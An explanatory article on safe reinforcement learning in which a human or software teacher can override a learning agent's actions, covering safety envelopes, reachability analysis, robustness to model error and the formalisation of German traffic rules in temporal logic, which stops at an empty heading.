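# Safe reinforcement learning with a teacher who can override the student

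## The student, the teacher and the override

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. It is not told the right action for each situation. In safe reinforcement learning with a teacher, the learning program is called the student. The student proposes an action at every step, and the teacher, which may be a human or a piece of software, can replace that action with another before it takes effect. This replacement is called an override, or intervention.

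Suppose a learning program is driving a car towards a stationary queue of traffic. At each moment the program receives a *state*, which consists of the gap to the last car in the queue and the car's speed. It then chooses an *action*, such as accelerating, holding its speed or braking. The state changes and the program receives a *reward*, say a small positive number for every metre of progress and a large negative number for a collision. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and learning means changing the policy. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities that one state follows another, make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the problem. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for what comes next.

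The student has to maximise the expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy that chased only the next reward would keep its speed up until it hit the queue. The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ takes the longer view: it is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. Braking early costs some progress now and can still have the higher $Q$, because the collision drops out of the sum. Many algorithms keep an estimate of $Q$ in a neural network and shift the policy toward actions whose estimate is high.

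When a teacher can override the student, it matters a good deal whose actions the student learns from. An on-policy algorithm learns from actions its current policy chose. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from actions another policy chose, such as an older version of the student or a teacher. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to compare ways of overriding them, using one algorithm of each type. Their off-policy algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, stores the agent's observation, its action, the reward and the next observation. Their on-policy algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, also stores the action's probability under the current policy, which is harder to use if someone else chose the action. Off-policy algorithms usually keep past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from random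 batches of them. Because the student keeps changing, these steps come from a mixture of past policies, as *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it. A teacher's actions can be added to the same buffer.

### Why trial and error is not safe by itself

A student that starts with no prior knowledge cannot tell a collision from any other event until it has had one. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that a model-free learner avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or something like it. Such a learner has no internal model to predict what an action will lead to. This is harmless in a video game, but a student driving on a road would have to crash before it learned to stop for a queue of traffic.

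In a simulator, the student can crash without doing harm. But the simulator has to be accurate in the ways that matter for the task, and Saunders and colleagues thought that simulating people accurately enough was infeasible for many tasks. Copying a human driver gives the student a much safer start, but the copy is never exact, and any deviation can produce an unsafe action. Further reinforcement learning can also introduce dangerous behaviour that the human never showed.

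A large penalty alone may not stop the student from repeating a catastrophic mistake. Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari games in which they had declared certain events catastrophic, such as the paddle in Pong going close to the bottom of the screen. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Agents that received the penalty caused far fewer, but the rate never settled at zero, even in Pong and Road Runner, where the penalty exceeded anything the agent could earn in an episode. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting how bad the catastrophe was and had to cause it again from time to time to relearn this.

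Blocking the actions worked better. A human did this for the first four and a half hours, and then a classifier trained to imitate the human took over. There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001 with it. These were toy catastrophes, though, and the team deliberately chose ones that a player can avert at the last moment.

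A teacher who waits for visible trouble before overriding the student may be too late, for example when a car is closing on a queue. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. The states from which the car can still stay safe for good, called its safety envelope, are therefore fewer than the states in which it has not yet crashed.

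### One step of the loop

At each step with a teacher present, the sensors report the gap and the speed, and the student proposes an action, such as holding its speed. An intervention rule then determines who is in control. The student's action goes through unless the rule triggers an override, in which case the teacher's action, perhaps firm braking, replaces it. After the car moves, the system receives a new state and a reward, and stores a record of the step for learning. The *proposed* action and the *executed* action can differ only during an override. When a person keeps control for several steps, the override is called a takeover.

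Designs differ in what else happens when the teacher overrides an action. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the human substitutes a safe action and replaces the reward with a penalty, while the system stores the state, the proposed action and whether the human blocked it. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a simpler scheme, in which a blocked action has no effect on the environment and the student gets back its current state with an extremely bad reward. This works when the environment stays the same until the student chooses again. A car at speed keeps moving in the meantime, so on a road the teacher has to supply an action of its own.

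There is no settled practice for storing the teacher's steps either. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) saves data from both the student and the teacher in the replay buffer. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers lane changing in simulated highway traffic, stores student and teacher samples separately and trains on both. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which trains a robot arm on tasks such as plugging in a USB connector, puts every step into the main buffer and copies the assisted ones into a second buffer, which starts out with demonstrations of the task.

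Seen from the outside, student and teacher together behave like one policy. Xue and colleagues write this mixed policy as

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(\cdot \mid s) = T(s)\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s) + \bigl(1 - T(s)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid s)$$

where $T(s)$ is the intervention rule and equals either 0 or 1. At 1 only the teacher's term survives, at 0 only the student's. The plus sign can mislead here, since the two actions never combine: at any given step one party has full control. The mixed policy drives the car, and it also generates the training data. The student therefore learns from states that the pair reached together, and Xue and colleagues warn that training can fail if these are very different from the states the student would reach alone.

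In this form the rule looks only at the state. Many rules also look at the proposed action, and then the same state can bring an override on one occasion and none on the next. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, give the mixed policy for that case:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[a \in A(s)] + \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)\,F(s)$$

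Here $A(s)$ is the set of actions the rule accepts in state $s$, and the bracketed term is 1 for those actions and 0 for all others. $F(s)$ is the probability that the student proposes an action outside the set. Suppose a student in Space Invaders sits behind its own barrier and proposes to fire with probability 0.2, move left with probability 0.5 and move right with probability 0.3. The rule rejects only firing, and the teacher always moves right. Then $F(s)$ is 0.2, and the pair moves left half the time, right half the time, and never shoots the barrier.

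*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) finds that most existing safety filters use all-or-nothing switching. These include filters that project the action, meaning that they replace the proposed action with the nearest safe one instead of a fixed substitute. The alternative is blended control. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), which is about people losing skill under AI assistance, gives the standard formula, which is the same weighted sum as above but with a weight $\alpha$ that can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the expert supplies the action three times in ten on average. That may help a learner, but it gives weak protection because a dangerous action that the student favours keeps most of its probability.

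### Four kinds of teacher

The teacher does not have to perform better than the student. Xue and colleagues do not assume that their teacher is optimal, and they point out that Usain Bolt's coach does not have to run faster than he does.

The teacher can be a person, as with safety drivers in self-driving cars. In Lin and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, a human with a hand controller can take over at any moment but serves only as a backup, because automated helpers make most of the corrections. The human intervention rate averaged 0.77% across five tasks, compared with 54% under an older method that left all corrections to the operator. People also override for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight participants supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections.

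The teacher can also be an expert policy, a program that has already learned to do the task or a related one. Peng and colleagues model theirs on a driving instructor sitting beside a learner. In a driving simulator, the expert overrides the student with a safe action whenever it assigns a low probability to the student's action. They prove a bound on the risk during training that is proportional to the expert's rate of unsafe actions, so the bound doubles if the expert acts unsafely twice as often.

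Engineers have long used something simpler, a backup controller designed from a physical model solely to keep the system safe. Run time assurance means monitoring a main controller as it runs and replacing its unsafe commands. In the simplex version, which Hamilton and colleagues include in their comparison, the backup takes over whenever the system is about to leave its safe set. The backup is usually worse than the main controller at the actual task. In the example of the car and the queue, a controller that only brakes hard in its lane would qualify as a backup, but it would never complete the trip.

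A shield is a program that a computer derives from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. For the car, that statement might be that the gap to the queue must never reach zero. Alshiekh and colleagues say a shield can sit before the student and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the student and correct a proposed action only if it is unsafe. They note that a shield can count as a teacher who provides safe actions only when absolutely necessary.

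### What is not an override

Feedback on behaviour that has already happened comes too late to override it. In learning from human preferences, people compare or rate stretches of past behaviour, and the system turns their judgements into a reward. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction, between a guardian who watches all the time and can intervene, and a human who evaluates trajectories once the agent has finished them. A rater can only give a low score to a recording of a collision that an instructor with a second brake pedal could have prevented.

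A limit on average cost is easier to confuse with an override, partly because some systems have both. The formal version is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds to the ordinary kind a cost $c_t$ at every step and a cost limit $d$. The student must then solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

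The constraint is weak because the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the ways a run might go. Suppose we count each collision as 1, ignore discounting, and set the limit at 0.01 per trip. A policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred then satisfies the constraint. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) distinguishes such cumulative constraints from instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step. Cumulative constraints suit a quantity like the energy an electric car may use before its next charge. Not hitting the queue is an instantaneous constraint.

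The student also has to learn to meet the constraint. A common method puts a weight on the cost and raises it while the cost is over the limit, so the weight can respond only after the costs have occurred. Huang and colleagues observe that constrained optimisation does not necessarily prevent individual hazardous actions early in training, before the learner has reliable estimates of safety. Their system keeps the constraint and adds a teacher's overrides. Compared with a purely constrained learner, it cut the crash ratio by 75% and drove 6.9% faster on average. These gains can't all be attributed to the override, because the system also changes how the student estimates value and how much weight it gives to the teacher's samples.

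Switching the system off is the remaining case. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list a mechanism for human intervention, or "emergency stop", as one of four things that researchers mean by safe reinforcement learning. They consider it mandatory for every real application but not enough to make an agent safe. A stop ends the run without showing the student what it should have done, whereas an override lets the run continue and, in the scheme of Peng and colleagues, shows the student a way out of the dangerous state. If someone cuts power to the driving program at motorway speed, the car also keeps rolling toward the queue, so something else has to act as the teacher and brake.

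## What a safety envelope is

An override helps only if the teacher still has an action that can keep the system safe. For the car approaching a queue, whether such an action exists depends on both the gap and the speed.

To separate the states that leave a way out from those that do not, engineers first describe what counts as a violation. They write each safety condition as a function of the state, $\varphi_i(s)$, which is zero or positive while the condition holds. The *admissible set* $C$ contains every state that meets all the conditions at that moment:

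$$C = \{\, s : \varphi_i(s) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

The car has a single condition, $\varphi(s) = d$, where $d$ is the gap to a point just short of the last bumper. It does not include speed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the admissible set because it has not hit the wall.

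Suppose the car in our example is travelling at a speed $v$ of 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at a rate $b$ of 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ m}$$

At 30 m from the queue, the car is in an admissible state but can no longer avoid a collision. Even if it brakes fully from this moment, it reaches the queue two seconds later, still travelling at 10 m/s. Roboticists call such states *inevitable collision states*.

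The safety envelope, written $E$, is a part of the admissible set without these states, and its defining property is *control invariance*. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, gives the standard definition for a system that moves in discrete steps:

$$\text{for every } s \in E \text{ there is an available action } a \text{ such that } f(s,a) \in E$$

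Here $f(s,a)$ is the next state. Since the next state is also in $E$, it too has an action that keeps the system in $E$, so the system can stay in $E$ forever. For the car, the states with $d \ge v^2/(2b)$ form an envelope. Under full braking, the gap and the remaining stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so a car that starts with enough room has enough until it stops, and then it can stay where it is.

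Hamilton and colleagues give a looser definition, which requires only that the next state be admissible. The lost car passes that test because a tenth of a second of braking brings it from 30 m to about 28 m from the queue, which is still admissible, and the test doesn't cover later states. The fault is more in the wording than in their experiments, where the prediction-based filters check a whole stretch of the future trajectory.

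A system can have many envelopes. The states in which the car stands still in front of the queue form one, but it is useless for driving. The largest envelope is called the *viability kernel*, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no policy starting outside it can stay safe forever. The kernel's size depends on which actions we count as available. If the car can only brake, the formula above describes the kernel exactly. If it can also swerve into an empty lane, the kernel includes some of the states at 30 m that are unsafe with braking alone.

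### Room for a late teacher

The figure of 40 m assumes that full braking starts at once. If the teacher needs a time $\tau$ to react, and the student holds its speed in the meantime, the car needs a gap of

$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 20 m/s, a 1 s delay moves the boundary to 60 m, while a 0.1 s delay moves it only to 42 m. A fast automatic teacher can therefore leave the student more room than a slow human one.

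| Speed | Gap needed with no delay | With a delay of 0.1 s | With a delay of 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 11 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 42 m | 60 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 93 m | 120 m |

These numbers are still too low if the student speeds up during the delay. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for that one second, the car covers 21 m, reaches 22 m/s and then needs another 48 m to stop, so the boundary moves to about 69 m. A designer who does not trust the student should base the calculation on the worst action it could take.

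For this reason the student gets a smaller *learning region* $L$ inside the envelope. It acts freely there, and the teacher takes over when it leaves. The three sets are nested, $L \subset E \subset C$, and the strip between the learning region and the edge of the envelope is the buffer zone. In *Real-DRL*, a system in which a physics-based teacher backs up a learning robot, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) say the buffer has to allow for computing time, communication delays, the interval between sensor readings, and the time the motors or brakes take to respond.

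Mao and colleagues define their learning region by shrinking the safety limits. If each limit has the form $|x_i| < c_i$, the student may operate where $|x_i| < \eta c_i$ for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1. This region is easy to compute, but it is not necessarily inside a safety envelope. For example, if the teacher took over at a gap of 20 m instead of 0 m, it would still be too late to avoid a collision when the car was travelling at 20 m/s. Mao and colleagues therefore require that, from wherever the student leaves the learning region, the teacher can return the system to it by the end of the teacher's turn, using only permitted actions and keeping the state within the original limits.

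An earlier design, described in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* by Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), starts from the envelope instead. The envelope is an ellipsoid, and the teacher takes over at the surface of a smaller ellipsoid with the same centre and shape. The learning region therefore lies inside the envelope, but the designer still has to make the buffer between the two surfaces wide enough for the delays.

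### Ways to find an envelope

The car's envelope is *explicit*, meaning that it has a formula. In general, an explicit envelope is the set of states where some function $h(s)$ is at least zero, so checking a state takes one quick calculation. To show that this set is invariant in continuous time, it is enough, under mild conditions, to check that at each point on the boundary, where $h(s) = 0$, some available action keeps $h$ from decreasing.

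Finding a good $h$ is the hard part. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the largest invariant set is difficult to compute for nonlinear systems with limited control inputs. Hobbs and colleagues write that the explicit sets engineers find for complex systems may be far smaller than the largest one. A smaller set keeps the student out of states where it would have been safe.

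An *implicit* envelope is defined by simulation instead of a formula. The computer simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over now, and accepts the present state if the simulated path stays admissible and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe. The second condition is needed because no simulation can run forever. For a road vehicle, the safe set can be standing still. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a holding circle for them, and a safe orbit for spacecraft.

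The check must require the car to finish at a standstill. Without this requirement, the lost car at 30 m would pass a check that simulates one second of full braking, because every state along the way is admissible. The car would end that second 12.5 m from the queue, still moving at 15 m/s.

Simulation is usually feasible even when a formula is not, and if the brakes or the surroundings change, engineers only have to update the model. But the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it reaches, and a simulation that checks the state at intervals can miss a violation between two checks. The backup controller also limits the size of the envelope. If it only brakes, the envelope leaves out states where the vehicle could stay safe only by swerving. *Predictive safety filters* avoid this limit by searching for any workable escape path instead of simulating one fixed controller. *A Decade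 of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that these filters only need a small invariant set for the path to end in.

*Reachability analysis* computes the largest envelope directly. It gives each state a value $V(s)$, the smallest safety margin that will occur in the future if the controller does its best from now on. The calculation starts with $V(s) = \varphi(s)$, the present margin, and then repeats the update

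$$V(s) \leftarrow \min\Bigl\{\varphi(s),\; \max_a V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

for all states. The first pass gives a negative value to states from which every action leads to a violation in one step. The second pass catches those that are two steps from an unavoidable violation, and so on until the values settle. The states with $V(s) \ge 0$ are then the viability kernel. (Stopping after one pass would give the loose definition of Hamilton and colleagues.) For the braking car, the answer is $V = d - v^2/(2b)$, the gap that will be left when the car has stopped. It is 20 m for a car at 60 m and minus 10 m for the lost car at 30 m.

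The usual method stores $V$ on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 grid points, and six variables would need a trillion. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes. Strictly, a robot that discovers new obstacles as it moves would have to repeat the whole calculation each time it finds one.

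Systems with many limits often use an ellipsoid, because it replaces a list of conditions with a single number. The state is inside if $s^\top P s < 1$, where the matrix $P$ sets the ellipsoid's shape. Mao and colleagues show how to choose $P$ so that the ellipsoid has the largest possible volume within a set of linear limits. For the limits $|x_1| < 1$ and $|x_2| < 2$, the result is

$$x_1^2 + \frac{x_2^2}{4} < 1$$

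This ellipse has an area of $2\pi \approx 6.28$ and the box around it has an area of 8, so the ellipse leaves out about 21% of the box. That share grows quickly with the number of variables, to about 69% with four and about 92% with six.

An ellipsoid can fit inside the limits without being invariant. Let $x_1$ be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane in metres and $x_2$ its sideways speed in metres per second. The state $x_1 = 0.7$, $x_2 = 1.4$ is inside the ellipse. If the vehicle can change its sideways speed by at most 1 m/s every second, it needs another 0.98 m to stop drifting and ends up 1.68 m from the centre, past the limit of 1 m. An ellipsoid becomes an envelope only when someone shows that a controller can hold the system inside it. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a mass on a damped spring, whose motion always carries the state towards smaller ellipses. Their ellipse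 covers about 69% of the admissible box, compared with 79% for the largest one that would fit.

Both student-teacher systems built on ellipsoids recompute a local safe region, or *patch*, when the teacher takes over, using a model updated with the latest sensor reading. In the version by Mao and colleagues, the patch must contain the current state and stay within the safety limits. For example, if the student leaves its region at 60% of a limit, a patch centred at 30% and covering minus 20% to 80% meets both conditions. The same calculation produces the teacher's controller and the proof that it can keep the system within the patch.

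Neural networks offer a way around the cost of reachability analysis. Derajić solves many example problems in advance and trains a network to predict the solution for obstacles the robot has just seen. The network does not predict $V$ itself. It predicts a correction $r(s)$, which can never be negative, and the system subtracts this from the measured distance to the obstacle:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \varphi(s) - r(s)$$

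For the car, the correct $r$ is the stopping distance. This design cannot label a state inside a detected obstacle as safe, however badly the network errs, but it can still label a lost state as safe. For example, if the network estimates the stopping distance at 25 m instead of 40 m, the car at 30 m gets a value of plus 5 m. Derajić also replaced the grid with a search over extreme control actions, which allowed training envelopes for systems with up to 13 state variables. No exact solution exists for comparison at that size, so the evidence that these envelopes work comes from simulated runs.

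### Certain and probabilistic safety

A proof of invariance gives certainty if the model is right. If wind or bumps can disturb the system, the designer has to assume a limit on their strength, and a single action must then keep the next state in the envelope for every disturbance within that limit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* applies the same idea to random dynamics, where an action is safe only if all of its possible outcomes lie in the envelope. This includes very unlikely outcomes, so if a gust can be arbitrarily strong, even rarely, there may be no safe action.

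A designer in that position can instead accept a small probability of failure, but it matters a great deal whether that probability covers a single step or a longer period. Suppose a controller acts ten times a second and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the envelope at each step. It takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so if the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in that hour is about 97%.

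Some recent guarantees are weaker than they may sound. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) start with a learned envelope. Their filter predicts a range for the safety of the student's action and switches to a safer policy when that range looks bad. It adjusts this switching rule according to how wrong its recent predictions were. They prove that, in the long run, the rate at which the filter misjudges its own uncertainty stays below a number the user chooses. In simulation, this method led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. However, the guarantee doesn't limit how often the student crashes, and it allows many misjudgements early on. They describe it as soft.

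### Ice, traffic and blind corners

All these envelopes depend on a model, and ice can make the model wrong within a second. If the car's braking falls from 5 to 1 m/s², its stopping distance at 20 m/s rises from 40 to 200 m. A car with 60 m to stop was well inside its envelope before the ice and is now far outside the true one, although the student did nothing wrong. The teacher may have no action left that would prevent a crash.

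Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, tested how a safety filter performs when it assumes the wrong amount of grip. They trained one network to give the safety envelope of a simulated car for any friction coefficient between 0.4 and 2.0, then gave it incorrect values. With the correct value, the car stayed on the track in all 30 trials at each level of grip they compared. When the true coefficient was 0.72 and the filter assumed 0.92, the car left the track in 73% of trials. When the filter assumed 0.52 on the same surface, 17% of trials failed. At a true value of 0.92, an error of 0.20 in either direction led to failure in roughly 40% of trials. When the assumed value was too low, the filter intervened as if the road were slippery, and its own corrections could take the car off the track.

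They then put the filter in a full-size car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the course. The car stayed within the boundaries in every session. All of these runs were on dry pavement, and the error in the assumed grip never reached the size that caused failures in simulation. Sahin and colleagues call their learned envelope uncertified, and it needs a good estimate of the grip, which a driver lacks on unforeseen ice.

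Mao and colleagues assume in their proof that the difference between the model and reality stays within a known bound. They acknowledge that a snow squall might break this assumption, so they add a mechanism that estimates the difference from sensor data and compensates for it. In a simulated test on rough ground with unexpected ice, their four-legged robot finished the course without falling or colliding, while four competing systems failed. The paper reports only one success or failure per system, which is too little data to estimate how often the method would work.

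One response is to state in advance the conditions under which the guarantee applies. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes it as a kind of social contract about when a robot must operate safely. Excluding ice from the domain makes the guarantee accurate, but someone still has to notice the ice and slow the car before it gets there.

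In traffic, the envelope also depends on what other people might do. Suppose the car ahead is also moving at 20 m/s and our teacher needs 1 s to react. If both cars can brake at 5 m/s², a gap of 20 m is enough. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m while ours needs 60 m, so the gap has to be at least 35 m. The guarantee holds only if nobody brakes harder than assumed. A designer can assume the worst about everyone, but in a dense crowd this may leave the robot with no permitted way forward (the *freezing robot problem*). Predicting what people will probably do leaves more room, but the guarantee then fails when someone does something else.

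An envelope can also change while the robot is moving. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) starts with an approximate envelope and keeps running the reachability update as new obstacles or wind appear. A more cautious version of the method first shrinks the envelope until it is invariant under the new conditions and only then lets it grow again. In tests, ground robots and quadcopters adapted to both kinds of change. The proofs assume that disturbances are bounded and that conditions stay constant between changes. Tonkens and colleagues also point out that a sudden change for the worse can leave the robot outside the new envelope before the first update is finished.

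Finally, the teacher may not know the state exactly, so every state that fits the readings has to be in the envelope. If the sensors can be wrong by 3 m about the gap and by 0.5 m/s about the speed, a car measured at 20 m/s might be doing 20.5 m/s and need 42 m to stop. The measured gap then has to be at least 45 m. Late readings have a similar effect, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns that too much delay in perception can invalidate a safety guarantee.

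Obstacles that the sensors cannot yet see limit how fast a car can safely go. On a bend where the driver can see only 50 m ahead, a stationary queue might begin just out of sight. With a delay of 1 s, the car can stop within 50 m only if it is going no faster than about 17.9 m/s. Derajić's general condition is that anything the robot has not yet seen must be far enough away for the robot to avoid it once it comes into view. This is not quite sufficient, because the robot has to avoid the new obstacle and the old ones at the same time. A car might be able to swerve left around a pedestrian who steps out from the right, or stay clear of a lorry on its left, but not both.

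## Turning rules and regulations into constraints

A rule against hitting the queue translates directly into a condition on the gap to the last vehicle, but most traffic law is harder to translate. German law, for instance, requires drivers to keep a distance that is generally large enough to stop behind the vehicle ahead, even if it brakes suddenly. Before a student can learn from this rule, someone has to decide what to measure, how hard braking must be to count as "sudden", and when exceptions apply.

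Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned German motorway rules into temporal logic formulas in four steps. They collected the relevant passages from national law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then rewrote each rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it before it was put into mathematics. Next they defined the measurable quantities, and finally they combined these into a formula. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, similarly began with the logical structure of a rule, using "keeps a safe distance" as a placeholder, and then defined the placeholder through position, velocity and acceleration.

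For the safe distance, Maierhofer and colleagues use

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_p^2}{2b_p} + v\tau$$

where $v$ and $b$ are the speed and braking rate of our car, $v_p$ and $b_p$ are those of the car ahead, and $\tau$ is our reaction time. They assume that our car can brake at 10 m/s² and the one ahead at 10.5 m/s², with a reaction time of 0.3 s. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the safe distance is then about 11 m. With a reaction time of 1 s it would be 32 m. The legal rule contains none of these numbers.

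Other vague words needed numbers too. A car is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are travelling at 10 km/h or less. In congestion, drivers may pass on the right at a "slightly higher speed", defined here as less than 20 km/h faster than the left lane.

### Rules about time

Many rules concern the order or timing of events. *Linear temporal logic* treats a drive as a sequence of moments, at each of which a basic statement such as "the car is in the right lane" is true or false. It adds four operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then":

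| Operator | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always, $\Box p$ or $G\,p$ | $p$ holds now and at every later moment | The car never hits anything |
| Eventually, $\Diamond p$ or $F\,p$ | $p$ holds now or at some later moment | The car reaches its exit |
| Next, $\bigcirc p$ | $p$ holds at the next moment | The brake lights come on one step after the pedal moves |
| Until, $p\,U\,q$ | $q$ holds at some point, and $p$ holds at every moment before it | The car waits until the light is green |

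Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, split each rule into a premise and a conclusion and put exceptions into the premise. The safe-distance rule of Maierhofer and colleagues also has this form. Slightly shortened, it is

$$G\bigl(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{other car in front} \wedge \neg\,\text{recent cut-in} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe distance}\bigr)$$

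The exception covers a driver whose gap has shrunk because someone else cut in. That driver must restore the gap, but the temporal operator "eventually" would let them put it off forever. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore use *metric temporal logic*, which attaches time intervals to the operators, and give the driver three seconds.

When a rule includes a deadline, current positions and speeds aren't enough to determine whether a car is complying. Two cars can have the same gap and speed while only one is still within the time allowed after a cut-in. Adding a clock to the state that counts the seconds since the last cut-in distinguishes them. The rule then defines an admissible set like any other, and computing a shield from a formula relies on the same method of tracking past events in the state.

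Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Of these, 62.9% kept the safe distance, 77.9% obeyed the speed rules, and 36.6% obeyed every rule tested. The 0.3 s reaction time made the distance rule quite lenient, so an overly strict formula can't explain the failures. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extended the approach to German intersections.

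### A score for compliance

A true-or-false verdict gives a student little to learn from, since 31 and 90 in a 30 zone are equally false. *Signal temporal logic* works on continuously measured quantities and gives each formula a *robustness* score, written $\rho$. The score is positive if the rule holds and negative if it is broken, and its size is the margin. For a speed limit of 30, the margin at each moment is $30 - v$. Larger formulas get their scores from smaller ones:

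$$\rho(p \wedge q) = \min(\rho(p), \rho(q)), \qquad \rho(G\,p) = \min_t \rho(p, t), \qquad \rho(F\,p) = \max_t \rho(p, t)$$

Adding "not" to a rule reverses the sign of its score. Suppose the speed limit is 30 and a car drives at 28, 29 and then 31. The margins are 2, 1 and −1. The rule "always within the limit" scores −1, the smallest margin, and "within the limit at some point" scores 2, the largest.

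Turning this score into a reward takes some care. If the student receives the margin as its reward at every step, the three steps add up to 2, a positive total for a drive that broke the limit. It would also earn more by crawling at 5 than by driving at 29. Rules measured in different units cause another problem, because the minimum compares metres with metres per second. A driver who is 5 m too close and 2 m/s too fast scores −5 because of the distance. With speed in km/h, the excess becomes 7.2, so the same driver scores −7.2 because of the speed. Designers have to scale the margins before combining them.

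### Training on German motorway rules

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, used robustness as a reward to make a car anticipate violations. Their planner looks two seconds ahead, which may not give a car overtaking a long lorry enough time to get back into the right lane before a no-overtaking sign. Every path the planner considers can be legal for those two seconds and still lead to a violation at 2.1 seconds.

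Two of the three rules came from Maierhofer and colleagues: the safe distance and a simplified ban on driving faster than traffic to the left. The third was new and required the car to be in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign. The method is a variant of *actor-critic* learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the return to expect from each state. Here a conventional motion planner replaces the actor. Every half second it generates possible paths, discards those that are physically impossible or lead to a collision, and picks the one with the best score from the rest. The score includes the critic's estimate, so a path scores lower if it ends in a state with a low expected return.

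The team trained the critic on 100 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways, with 20,000 steps for each rule. No-overtaking signs did not appear in the recordings, so the team inserted one in each scene. The reward combined robustness with a bonus for progress, weighted 10 to 8.

In the clearest result, with a sign 300 m down the road, the baseline (a plain robustness score) began to fall 50 m before the sign, and the critic's estimate about 70 m before it. The critic's estimate also fell earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car on the left needs time to move over. However, the critic was given the distance to the sign from up to 100 m away, and the baseline only from 50 m. With the longer range, the baseline might have fallen just as early.

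The critic's predictions for the safe-distance rule eventually explained about 90% of the variation in returns. Its predictions for the rule about traffic to the left remained erratic, which Huang, Mair and colleagues attribute to the many interactions between vehicles. They present learning curves and maps of the critic's estimates but no violation rates, so it is unclear how much less often the car would break the rules.

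### Training on the UK Highway Code

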